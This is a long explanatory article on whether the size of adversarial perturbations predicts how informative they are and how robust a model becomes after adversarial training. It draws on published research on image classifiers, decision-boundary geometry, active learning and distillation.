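# Does the size of an adversarial perturbation predict how informative it is and how robust the trained model becomes?

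## What do size, information and robust generalisation mean here?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to push a machine-learning classifier towards a wrong answer. The standard examples are images. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a picture of a whale beside a copy with faintly altered pixels. The two look the same to a person, but the network labels the copy a turtle. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), random noise has to be very large before it fools most networks, while a tiny change in the right direction fools nearly any network on nearly any input.

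Attackers can use such perturbations to break a classifier. Researchers also use them to find where a classifier separates one class from another, and to train more robust classifiers. One might expect larger perturbations to reveal more than tiny ones and to make better training material. Testing this requires defining the terms first, because people use "size" for several different quantities here and "information" for several more.

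### The classifier and its boundary

A neural network receives an image as a long list of numbers, x. It computes a score for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest logit. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs at which their logits are equal. The decision boundary itself is the part of this set where no third class has a higher logit. With only two classes, the network's choice depends only on the difference between the logits, f(x), which is positive for one class, negative for the other and zero on the boundary.

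The size of a perturbation depends on the norm, the rule used to measure its length. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. For example, each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 0.01 gives a perturbation with ℓ∞ size 0.01 and ℓ2 size about 0.55. Changing just one number by 0.55 gives practically the same ℓ2 size but an ℓ∞ size 55 times larger.

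### Adversarial training and the 8/255 budget

Most attacks fix a budget ε, the largest perturbation size allowed, and search within it for the perturbation δ that raises the classifier's loss the most. The loss, which training tries to lower, is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD starts at a random point within the budget, works out which direction raises the loss for each input number, moves every number a fixed step in that direction, trims any total change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

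Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed this search inside the training loop. Their objective is:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. In practice, each training step perturbs a batch of images to attack the current network, then takes a gradient step on the weights as if the perturbed images were the real ones. Danskin's theorem justifies this use of the gradient when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues concede that neither condition holds for their networks, and rely on observing that the adversarial loss falls steadily anyway.

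For CIFAR-10 they trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale used for colour values in image files, taking seven PGD steps of size 2. Software usually rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, so the budget is written in the literature as 8/255, or about 0.031. It allows an attack to shift every colour value in the picture by up to about 3% of its range. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained with the same budget in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, and Robey (2024) still reports CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. The budget is a convention about which changes leave a picture looking the same, and it has no special mathematical significance. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the customary ℓ∞ budget is 0.3, nearly ten times as large. The 8/255 figure also does not carry over to the ℓ2 norm, because a perturbation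 that moves every colour value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 128/255 that Rice and colleagues used on the same pictures.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a particular attack and budget, both of which need to be stated. The wider of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained was right on 87.3% of unperturbed test images. With a budget of 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget.

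### Robust generalisation and robust overfitting

Robust generalisation is the degree to which robustness learned on the training inputs holds on unseen ones. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) measures it as robustness on test data. Robustness on training data can't replace this measure, because during adversarial training it can keep rising while robustness on test data falls, a problem that ordinary training mostly lacks.

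Rice and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Its robust error on test images (the complement of robust accuracy) fell to 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update. By the end of training, robust test error had climbed to 51.4%, although the network kept improving on perturbed training images. They call this pattern robust overfitting, and they also found it on three other image datasets and under both norms. On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, robust test error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5% by the end of training.

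This makes comparisons between training methods unreliable. TRADES, a refinement of adversarial training, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, which researchers took for a substantial advance over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues then got 43.2% by stopping plain PGD training early. A difference in robustness between two training budgets could likewise come from when each run stopped.

### The budget, the length used and the minimum perturbation

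A budget is a setting that somebody chooses. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead define an adversarial perturbation as the shortest change that alters the classifier's answer, so its length depends on the classifier and the input. This is the minimum perturbation, and its size is the boundary distance, or margin, of that input. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues present the two definitions as versions of one optimisation problem. One version minimises the length of the perturbation, and the other maximises the loss under a constraint on that length. Both solutions are called "adversarial perturbations", which causes much of the confusion.

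Size can also mean the length of the perturbation an attack actually used. Nothing in a search for high loss makes it stop at the decision boundary, so it often continues to the edge of the budget. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates how optimising a loss under a distance limit can return an adversarial example far from the original image when a closer one exists. The excess can be large, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found when they compared FGSM with their own algorithm, DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the boundary by a flat surface and steps to it. They ran FGSM at the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images. The average ℓ2 perturbation, relative to the length of the image, was 0.030 with DeepFool and 0.13 with FGSM for one CIFAR-10 network, and 0.0027 and 0.035 for an ImageNet network. Even DeepFool's lengths are only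 upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, because a better search might find a closer point on it.

A small budget makes an attack weak, while a small minimum perturbation means the input is so close to the boundary that even a weak attack succeeds. Robustness is defined using both quantities. A correctly classified input withstands a perfect attack with budget ε exactly when its distance to the boundary is greater than ε. Robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and further than ε from the boundary, and a robustness curve shows how boundary distances are spread over the test set. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also list the average boundary distance as a measure of robustness, which doesn't require a budget. On either measure, a more robust model has longer minimum perturbations for its test inputs, but this doesn't imply that longer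 perturbations are better to train on.

### A linear example

For example, the classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 takes two numbers as input, and its boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. The weight vector w = (3, 4) has length 5 and is perpendicular to that line. Its direction is called the boundary's normal and describes how the boundary is oriented. For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the minimum ℓ2 perturbation in closed form as −f(x)w/‖w‖², which here is the perpendicular step from x to the line.

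At the point (3, 4), f is 20. The minimum perturbation is −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), with length 4, and it lands on the boundary at (0.6, 0.8). At (1, 1), f is 2. The minimum perturbation there is (−0.24, −0.32), with length 0.4, and it lands at (0.76, 0.68). Dividing each perturbation by its length gives the same normal, (−0.6, −0.8). A straight line is determined by one point on it and its normal, so either perturbation, together with its landing point, determines the whole boundary, even though the one from (1, 1) is a tenth as long as the other.

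A loss-raising attack with an ℓ2 budget of 1 moves both points the full distance. It moves (1, 1) to (0.4, 0.2), where f is −3 and the label has changed, and (3, 4) to (2.4, 3.2), where f is still 15 and the label is unchanged. The budget and the length used are 1 for both points, but the original points are 0.4 and 4 from the boundary.

The result about the normal is specific to the ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the minimum perturbation is (−2/7, −2/7) from (1, 1) and (−20/7, −20/7) from (3, 4). Both lie along the diagonal rather than along the normal, so they show the signs of the two weights but not that one weight is larger than the other. Since the direction is the same from both points, the longer perturbation is again no more informative about orientation than the shorter one.

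### Information about what?

So far in the example, "informative" has meant informative about where the boundary lies and which way it faces. How much someone learns about the boundary depends on what they can observe as well as on the perturbation. Suppose the step from (1, 1) keeps its direction but is half as long, at 0.2. It ends at (0.88, 0.84), still on the original side. Someone who sees only labels learns only that the boundary is not within 0.2 in that direction. Someone who sees the logit sees it fall from 2 to 1 and, if they know the classifier is linear, can work out that another 0.2 will reach the boundary. According to *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* (2021), the critical information for attackers who see only labels is mostly the boundary's normal, which they have to estimate from many queries.

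A perturbation can also carry information about the classes themselves, such as what distinguishes pictures of dogs, which is different from information about where the boundary lies. Papers seem to disagree about this. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) remarks in passing that adversarial perturbations are so small that they "don't carry semantic meaning". Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, say more carefully that the usual bounded attacks do not visibly reduce the information about the true class, because the object looks the same as before, whereas what they call directed attacks do reduce it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) holds that adversarial inputs can encode information about the wrong class that the attack targeted, and that this information generalises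 to new data. These claims may conflict less directly than they seem to, because Clarysse and colleagues are describing what is visible in the image, while the 2019 paper is describing what a network can learn from it.

A perturbed input can also add a lot or very little to training, regardless of what it reveals about the boundary. If both points in the linear classifier example truly belong to the positive class and the loss is the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−f)), a step of length 0.2 towards the boundary raises the loss at (1, 1) by about 0.19. The same step at (3, 4) raises it by less than four billionths, because f only drops from 20 to 19 and the classifier is still extremely confident. The two steps have the same length and direction, and neither crosses the boundary, but only the first gives training much to correct. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware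 Perturbation Budget* (2024) states a theorem that gradient-based attacks within one fixed radius increase the loss more for examples whose loss is already high.

A rise in loss is one possible measure of training value. Zhang and colleagues propose another, adversarial certainty, which is the variance of the model's logits on each example produced by an attack, averaged over the examples. A low value means the model's predictions are uncertain. They hypothesise that less certain examples are better for training. The measure can rank two models even when the attack budget is the same for both.

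### The intuition in its two readings

The idea that small perturbations are poor probes and poor training material has no canonical statement. Different papers state parts of it, mostly in terms of the perturbation budget or the distance searched. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) calls it intuitive that training with a larger budget than the one expected at test time gives the model harder cases to learn from. It also lists reasons to limit the budget, including that large budgets are unreasonable for examples near the boundary. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a model whose robust accuracy fell faster than that of competing models as the test budget grew, and attributes this to training on minimally perturbed examples. *Decision Boundary Analysis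 of Adversarial Examples*, by He, Li and Song, argues that information from more directions and greater distances better characterises how adversarial examples relate to the model.

If size means the budget ε, the intuition is that a larger ε yields perturbations that reveal more about the decision boundary, contain more information about the classes and make the trained model more robust. Since ε is a setting, one can test this by varying it and holding everything else fixed.

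If size means boundary distance, the claim is that inputs with large minimum perturbations are the informative ones, and that boundary examples (correctly classified inputs with a small boundary distance) are of little use as probes or training data. Testing this requires comparing inputs under a single model, or training on some inputs and not others.

In the linear example, these readings give opposite results. Shrinking the budget at (1, 1) makes the attack change the loss less. Moving the starting point from (3, 4) to (1, 1) shrinks the minimum perturbation but makes the same attack change the loss far more. The intuition could therefore hold for budgets but not for boundary distances, so an experiment on one is not yet evidence about the other.

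## Does a longer perturbation reveal more about the decision boundary?

A perturbation must be long enough to reach the decision boundary, but once it has crossed, its direction and the boundary's curvature matter more than its length. This holds whether size means the perturbation budget or the distance to the boundary. There is still a serious argument for searching further than most attacks do, and a long minimum perturbation provides one extra piece of information.

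### The case for searching further

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that most networks tolerate a lot of random noise. A search in random directions therefore has to go far to reach the decision boundary, and one with a small radius can miss it altogether.

He et al. demonstrated the problem by breaking region classification, a defence that samples only points close to the input. Cao and Gong proposed this defence in 2017. It classifies many perturbed copies of an input, drawn from a small hypercube around it, and returns the majority answer. This works against minimal adversarial examples because they are just across the boundary, where most small random changes lead back to the correct class. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, region classification got 71% of such examples right, while the network alone got none.

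OptMargin, an attack devised by He and colleagues, looks for a short perturbation that fools the network at the perturbed image and at 19 shifted copies of it. They measured size as root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of input values. On the 0-to-255 scale, OptMargin perturbations for that CIFAR-10 network averaged 1.13, against 0.82 for the minimal examples. This modest increase cut the accuracy of region classification from 71% to 5%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 95% to 1% in the same comparison.

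To tell OptMargin examples from ordinary images, He and colleagues searched further out from each image until the network's predicted class changed. They searched along 1,000 random directions for CIFAR-10 and both ways along 784 directions for MNIST, recording the distance and the neighbouring class each time. They trained a small network to detect adversarial examples from the sorted distances and the shares of directions that led to the most common neighbouring classes. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the detector wrongly flagged 3.6% of ordinary images and missed 1.2% of OptMargin examples. For an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier, it was at least 90.4% accurate for any mix of ordinary and adversarial images.

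The wider surroundings of an input contain information that a small hypercube lacks. Distance here means how far from the input the detector searched, not the training budget or the input's distance to the boundary. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this distance, because the detector also used more directions than region classification, recorded distances and neighbouring classes instead of taking a vote, and had a trained network to interpret them. Any of these differences could account for part of the gain.

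The images with the longest perturbations in this comparison were the hardest to recognise as adversarial from their surroundings. FGSM perturbations for the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had an RMS size of 8. A detector trained on the resulting images missed 32.9% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary images, although He and colleagues had fewer successful FGSM examples to train it on. A long perturbation can move an image so far past the boundary that its surroundings look much like those of an ordinary image.

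Paiton et al. also object that He et al. clipped pixel values to the valid range before classifying each perturbed MNIST image, which changes the direction of the perturbation. When Paiton et al. repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no two of the supposedly perpendicular directions were still perpendicular, and most angles were far below 90 degrees. The search therefore covered the input space unevenly. This matters more for claims about the overall shape of the boundary than for the detector, since ordinary and adversarial images went through the same procedure.

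### What a single boundary point shows

The case against length rests on a short piece of geometry. Let F(x) be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the rival class, so that F is zero on the boundary. The minimum ℓ2 perturbation δ takes the input x to a boundary point p = x + δ. If δ were not perpendicular to the boundary at p, one could slide p a little way along the boundary and get closer to x, so δ would not be the minimum. In symbols, the condition for a minimum is:

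δ = −λ∇F(p)

Here ∇F(p) is the gradient of F at p, which points along the boundary's normal, and λ is a positive number that makes the lengths match. Dividing δ by its length gives the unit normal, whether that length is 0.1 or 10. The linear example in the previous section is a special case. For a curved boundary, the result holds only if the boundary is smooth at p and the search has found the true minimum.

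A short perturbation at one image can also give some indication of how the boundary is oriented near other images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the normals to the boundary near different images are highly correlated, and that a network's minimum perturbations span only a low-dimensional part of the input space.

When size means distance to the boundary, a longer perturbation does reveal more, but mostly about where the boundary is not. If δ is the minimum perturbation, there is no boundary within ‖δ‖ of the input, so a longer δ rules out a larger ball. Its length also limits how sharply the boundary can bend around the input. Paiton and colleagues point out that the boundary can bend towards the input at its nearest point (positive curvature) only if the radius of curvature is greater than the distance, because otherwise some other boundary point would be nearer.

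Curvature limits what one point shows about the rest of the boundary. For example, suppose an input at (0, 0) has the minimum perturbation (0, 1). The boundary could be a horizontal line at height 1, or it could be a circle of radius 2 around (0, −1), which also passes through (0, 1), has the same normal there and comes no closer to the input. One unit to the side, the line is still at height 1 but the circle has dropped to 0.73, and two units to the side the circle is at −1. Both boundaries give the same minimum perturbation, so we can't tell from it which one the model has.

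A boundary with curvature κ departs from its flat approximation by about κt²/2 at a sideways distance t, so how far the approximation holds depends on κ. Making the whole example ten times larger makes the minimum perturbation ten times longer, but the line and the circle are still just as hard to tell apart.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the loss of image networks as nearly flat in most input directions and strongly curved in a few. A single normal should then predict the boundary well for most sideways moves and badly for some. Identifying the badly predicted moves requires measuring in many directions.

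### Fifty perpendicular directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues made such measurements in four steps:

1. They start from a correctly classified test image and search for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the network's answer while keeping every pixel value valid. The optimiser balances the length of the perturbation against the reciprocal of the classifier's loss.
2. They search again for the shortest perturbation at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and continue until they have 50. These directions span a subspace, a slice of the input space in which the boundary is unusually close to the image.
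3. Within the subspace spanned by the first few directions, and then by more and more of them, they draw 100 random directions. Along each, they find the boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the interval between a point with the original answer and a point with a different one.
4. At boundary points they calculate the principal curvatures, which describe how strongly the surface bends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A boundary in the 3,072-dimensional input space of CIFAR-10 has 3,071 of them. They are the eigenvalues of the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the normal turns as one moves along the surface.

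The lengths are upper bounds because each search is approximate and builds on earlier ones. The fourth step needs second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues used networks with a smooth activation function instead of the usual piecewise-linear one. They report that this hardly changed accuracy.

They also checked their curvature formula on spheres, where every principal curvature should be one divided by the radius. Their formula was correct to within rounding error. A formula from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli was off by several orders of magnitude on the largest spheres, but by less than a tenth on the smallest. A formula that Poole and colleagues published in 2016 had errors that exactly match the effect of one spurious zero among otherwise correct curvatures. Each point has thousands of curvatures, so that error would hardly affect an average.

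The main sample was 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, with 50 directions for each image. The curvature measurements used 50 images and ten directions. The main comparison was between two ResNet-50 networks, one trained naturally (on unperturbed images) and one trained adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

### Adversarial training moved the boundary outwards

According to the paper's abstract, boundary distances and curvatures "reduce near dataset samples after adversarial training", but the body reports that boundary distance increases and curvature decreases. The measurements support the body. Along the first direction, the naturally trained network's accuracy was 51.4% at an ℓ2 length of 0.1, 1.9% at 0.25 and zero at 0.5. The adversarially trained network was still 65.4% accurate at 0.5 and 36.3% accurate at 1.

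These percentages are scaled by each network's accuracy on unperturbed images, and undoing the scaling gives counts out of the 100 images. For the natural network, 54 images were more than 0.1 from the boundary and only two were more than 0.25 away. For the adversarially trained network, 72 were more than 0.5 away and 40 were more than 1 away. The median boundary distance therefore rose from a little over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1.

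The CIFAR-10 networks that He and colleagues trained gave fairly similar results. Their minimal attack needed an average RMS change of 0.82 before adversarial training and 3.83 after it, or ℓ2 lengths of about 0.18 and 0.83 on the 0-to-1 scale. They trained with an ℓ∞ budget, so the agreement doesn't depend on one training recipe.

The boundary was also close in many directions. The tenth perpendicular direction still reached it within 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images on the natural network, and within 2 for 81 images on the adversarially trained network. Across the 50 directions, distances grew smoothly and slowly as Paiton and colleagues added dimensions. They take this as evidence against the ideas that adversarial examples are isolated points or that the boundary reaches images only through sharp protrusions. If they are right, a short minimum perturbation indicates that the boundary is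 near across a large subspace.

However, they reported distances only where the boundary point was a valid image, which was true for at least 40% of the random directions for the natural network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is probably further away in the missing directions, so the reported distances may make it seem closer than it is in the subspace as a whole.

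Outside such a subspace, the minimum perturbation can be a poor measure of the typical distance to the boundary. He and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST brought the boundary closer to ordinary images in random directions but increased the RMS size of the perturbation their minimal attack needed from 0.073 to 0.088. On CIFAR-10, both distances increased.

### Where the boundary curves

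Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative principal curvatures at every boundary point they examined. The boundary between an image and its adversarial examples was more curved on average than the boundary between two test images. It was also more curved within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. On the natural network, the mean curvature near images tended to be negative, so the boundary bent away from the image more than towards it.

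The path from one test image to another is at least as long as the minimum adversarial perturbation and usually much longer. It crosses the decision boundary at a different place, where the boundary is flatter. Studying how the classifier fails near real images therefore requires the short perturbation, while studying how it separates typical images of two classes requires the longer path.

Adversarial training flattened the boundary, more so near images than far from them, and much more in the adversarial subspaces than in random ones. As a result, the adversarially trained network's longer minimum perturbations reach the boundary at points where the normal predicts more of the surrounding surface. But the training changed distance and curvature together, so the length of these perturbations isn't what makes them more informative. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues similarly note that how easily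 an attack can fool a classifier at a given input depends on the distance to the boundary, not on its shape.

These findings held up reasonably well in repeated experiments. A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, showed similar patterns, although its curvature check used only ten images and eight directions. Differences between architectures were much smaller than those between training methods.

### More varied neighbours, further away

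Each of the 50 directions leads to a wrong class. Paiton and colleagues measured the variety of these classes by their entropy, which is higher when the directions are spread more evenly over more classes. On the ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten original classes. For deer it rose from 1.41 to 1.98, while for ships it fell from 1.74 to 1.39. The average over all ten rose from 1.52 to 1.70.

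The effect was weaker on the larger network, where entropy rose for six of the ten classes and the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66. Entropy for cats rose from 1.56 to 1.97 on the smaller network but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 on the larger one. With only ten images per class, results for individual classes are not very reliable.

After adversarial training, the classes near an image become more varied even though the boundary is farther away. Paiton and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes fuller use of the high-dimensional input space, and that the classes near an image then depend less on similarity of meaning. A simpler explanation may be that they counted classes over a fixed number of directions, not within a fixed distance. The 50 directions are longer on the adversarially trained network, so they sample a wider neighbourhood, which may contain more classes. Counting the classes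 within the same multiple of each image's boundary distance would help to separate these explanations.

Longer perturbations may reveal more about the decision boundary, because they can reach classes that no short perturbation reaches. However, the variety comes from following many directions, because a single perturbation that crosses the boundary once shows only one neighbouring class, however long it is.

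### Choosing which images to label

An older tradition holds that, contrary to the intuition about boundary distance, the inputs closest to the boundary are the most informative. Suppose 1,000 points on a line belong to class A up to some threshold and to class B beyond it. Labelling the middle point rules out half of the possible thresholds, labelling the middle of the remaining range rules out half of the rest, and about ten labels find the threshold. Each label goes to a point near the current best guess at the boundary. Labelling distant points would add nothing, because their classes are already known.

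Active learning applies this idea when labels are expensive, using the current model to choose which images a person should label next. Margin-based active learning picks images near the model's decision boundary. In *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, Ducoffe and Precioso (2018) used adversarial perturbations to estimate each image's distance to that boundary. Their method, DFAL, trains a network on the images labelled so far, runs DeepFool on a random pool of unlabelled images, and selects those with the smallest ℓ2 perturbations for a person to label. It then adds each selected image and its perturbed copy to the training set, both with the person's label, and retrains the network.

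LeNet5, a small network, reached 98.02% accuracy on MNIST with 1,000 labeled images chosen by DFAL and 95.31% with 1,000 chosen at random. Training on all 60,000 labels gave 99.04%. DFAL needed 1,210 labels to come within half a percentage point of full training, while core-set selection, which picks images that cover the dataset well regardless of the boundary, needed 1,810.

DFAL did not always beat random selection, although Ducoffe and Precioso write that it did. In their results with 100 labels on a dataset of shoes and bags, LeNet5 reached 94.62% accuracy with DFAL and 95.50% with random images. On the same dataset, core-set selection needed 860 labels to match full training, while DFAL needed 1,070. Choosing the images with the most uncertain predictions, another way to look for points near the boundary, did far worse than random selection on MNIST with 100 labels.

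DFAL also combines selecting images near the boundary with adding perturbed copies of them. Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025) tested these two steps separately in *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*. Their score is the area under the curve of accuracy against number of labels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Besides FGSM copies, they tried copies from a formal verifier, a program that systematically searches a bounded region around an image. They had it return up to ten different perturbations per image by excluding those it had already found.

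| Images chosen and copies added | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no copies | 0.8079 | 0.7203 | 0.3706 |
| Smallest perturbation, no copies | 0.8356 | 0.7163 | 0.3664 |
| Smallest perturbation, one copy (DFAL) | 0.8554 | 0.7533 | 0.3767 |
| Random, up to ten FGSM copies | 0.8522 | 0.7575 | 0.3697 |
| Random, up to ten verifier copies | 0.8408 | 0.7640 | 0.3878 |

Without perturbed copies, choosing images near the boundary helped on MNIST but did slightly worse than random choice on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding one perturbed copy per image improved the score on all three datasets. Random images with verifier copies beat DFAL on FashionMNIST and had the best CIFAR-10 score of any method Spiegelman and colleagues tried. DFAL's success therefore seems to come more from training on small perturbations than from choosing images near the boundary.

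Spiegelman and colleagues suspect that the verifier copies work well because they are diverse. The verifier finds perturbations in different directions, whereas FGSM can only vary the length of a perturbation along one gradient direction. The verifier copies were also further apart than the FGSM copies in the network's internal representation. This explanation fits the geometry, but FGSM copies did better than verifier copies for random images on MNIST.

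Other work also limits the claim that images near the boundary teach the most. *Exploring Adversarial Examples for Efficient Active Learning in Machine Learning Classifiers* (2021) selected images by their DeepFool distance and found that random selection always did better with a larger unlabelled pool. According to *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022), uncertain examples help when labels are plentiful, while easier and more typical ones help when labels are scarce. With few labels, the model's boundary may be far from the real division between the classes, so images near the model's boundary need not be near the real one.

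### Copying a classifier from its boundary

Knowledge distillation avoids that difficulty because the boundary to learn already exists. A small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger, trained "teacher". In *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) added images near the teacher's boundary to the student's training data.

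Their search starts from a training image and picks a rival class, favouring classes to which the teacher gives higher probability for that image. It then moves the image in the direction that closes the gap between the two classes' logits. Each step is proportional to the remaining gap plus a small constant, so the steps shrink near the boundary but still carry the image across. The search stops at the first crossing. It discards the image if a third class becomes the top prediction or if the image hasn't crossed after ten steps. The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities on these images as well as on the originals.

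On CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs, a small student reached 86.02% accuracy on its own, 86.66% with ordinary distillation and 87.32% with the boundary images. The gain from the boundary images grew as Heo and colleagues cut the training data from 100% to 20%. They also compared the student's boundary with the teacher's. Ordinary distillation mainly brought the student's boundary distances closer to the teacher's, while the boundary images also brought the perturbation directions closer. In this experiment, then, the student learned about the boundary's orientation from short perturbations, which it mostly did not learn from ordinary distillation.

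Being near the boundary doesn't explain the whole gain. When Heo and colleagues replaced their boundary images with other kinds, the student's accuracy was 86.73% with random noise, 86.95% with DeepFool and 87.06% with FGSM. DeepFool searches for the nearest boundary and FGSM doesn't, yet FGSM did slightly better. Which part of the boundary the student saw also mattered. When the rival class was picked at random, the full method's accuracy fell to 87.08%, losing over a third of its gain over ordinary distillation. Accuracy also suffered if the boundary images were used until the end of training, so Heo and colleagues phased them out three quarters of the way through.

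## Can a classifier learn the classes from small perturbations alone?

A classifier can learn to recognise ordinary images from training data in which the only useful clue to each label is a small adversarial perturbation. Size here means the budget ε, since none of this work compares inputs by their distance to the decision boundary. A larger budget makes the clue stronger relative to the misleading content of the image, but in the simplest theory it doesn't change the perturbation's direction. Some perturbations fool a classifier without containing anything a new classifier can use.

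The distillation experiments of Heo and colleagues don't answer this question, because their student network also learned from ordinary images and the teacher's probabilities. A stricter test has to make the perturbation the only useful source of information about the classes.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues designed such a test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Researchers now call it perturbation learning. For CIFAR-10 it has six steps:

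1. Train a network (a ResNet-50) in the ordinary way on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In the random version, the target is equally likely to be any of the ten classes. In the fixed version, it is always the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Run PGD for 100 steps of size 0.1 to make the network as confident as possible in the target class, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
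4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the result looks like a cat with the label "deer".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test the new network on unperturbed test images with their correct labels.

Adversarial training also uses perturbed images, but it keeps their correct labels and is meant to make the model robust. Perturbation learning only tests whether the perturbations contain information about the classes.

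Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The ℓ2 budget there was 3. The new networks had the following accuracies on unperturbed test images:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
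| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the visible content of a training image is unrelated to its label, so a network that relied on visible content would do no better than guessing. With fixed targets it would do worse, because it would learn to label cats as deer, for example, and get almost every test image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is therefore more striking than the higher accuracy with random targets. The new network must have found something in the perturbations of images labeled "deer" that also occurs in real pictures of deer.

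The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge. The dataset sorts 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups, and 118 of those classes are dogs. If the test images are spread evenly over the 203 classes, about 58% of them show dogs, and the scores mostly reflect how well the network recognises dogs.

### Small to a person, long for the network

An ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about 2.3 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is hardly visible. But it is large compared with the distance to the decision boundary. The ordinarily trained network of Ilyas and colleagues classified 4.49% of test images correctly when attacked with perturbations of size up to 0.25, and none when the limit was 0.5, so every test image was either less than 0.5 from the boundary or misclassified to begin with.

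The attack in step 3, like others that optimise a loss, doesn't stop at the decision boundary. Its 100 steps could cover a distance of 10, so only the budget limits the perturbation's size. Reaching one particular class may take a longer perturbation than reaching the nearest wrong class, but most of these perturbations probably still go well past the boundary. The experiment shows that perturbations too faint for people to notice can contain class information, but not that minimum perturbations contain enough for a classifier to learn from.

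### Features that an attack can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues explain their result using non-robust features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attack can reverse its correlation with the label.

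Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation budget. Suppose that y·f(x) averages 0.3 and that a perturbation of size ε can lower it by 2ε on every image. A budget of 0.1 lowers the average to 0.1, so the feature is robust, but a budget of 0.2 lowers it to −0.1, which makes the feature non-robust. A larger budget therefore lets an attack change more kinds of features. With a large enough budget, the attack could add a visible deer to the image, and it would be unsurprising that a network learned about deer from the result.

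Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the perturbations encode only the quirks of the network they came from. They trained five network architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that reached higher accuracy on the ordinary test set after this training were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled more often. One would expect this if different networks learn the same non-robust features from the data.

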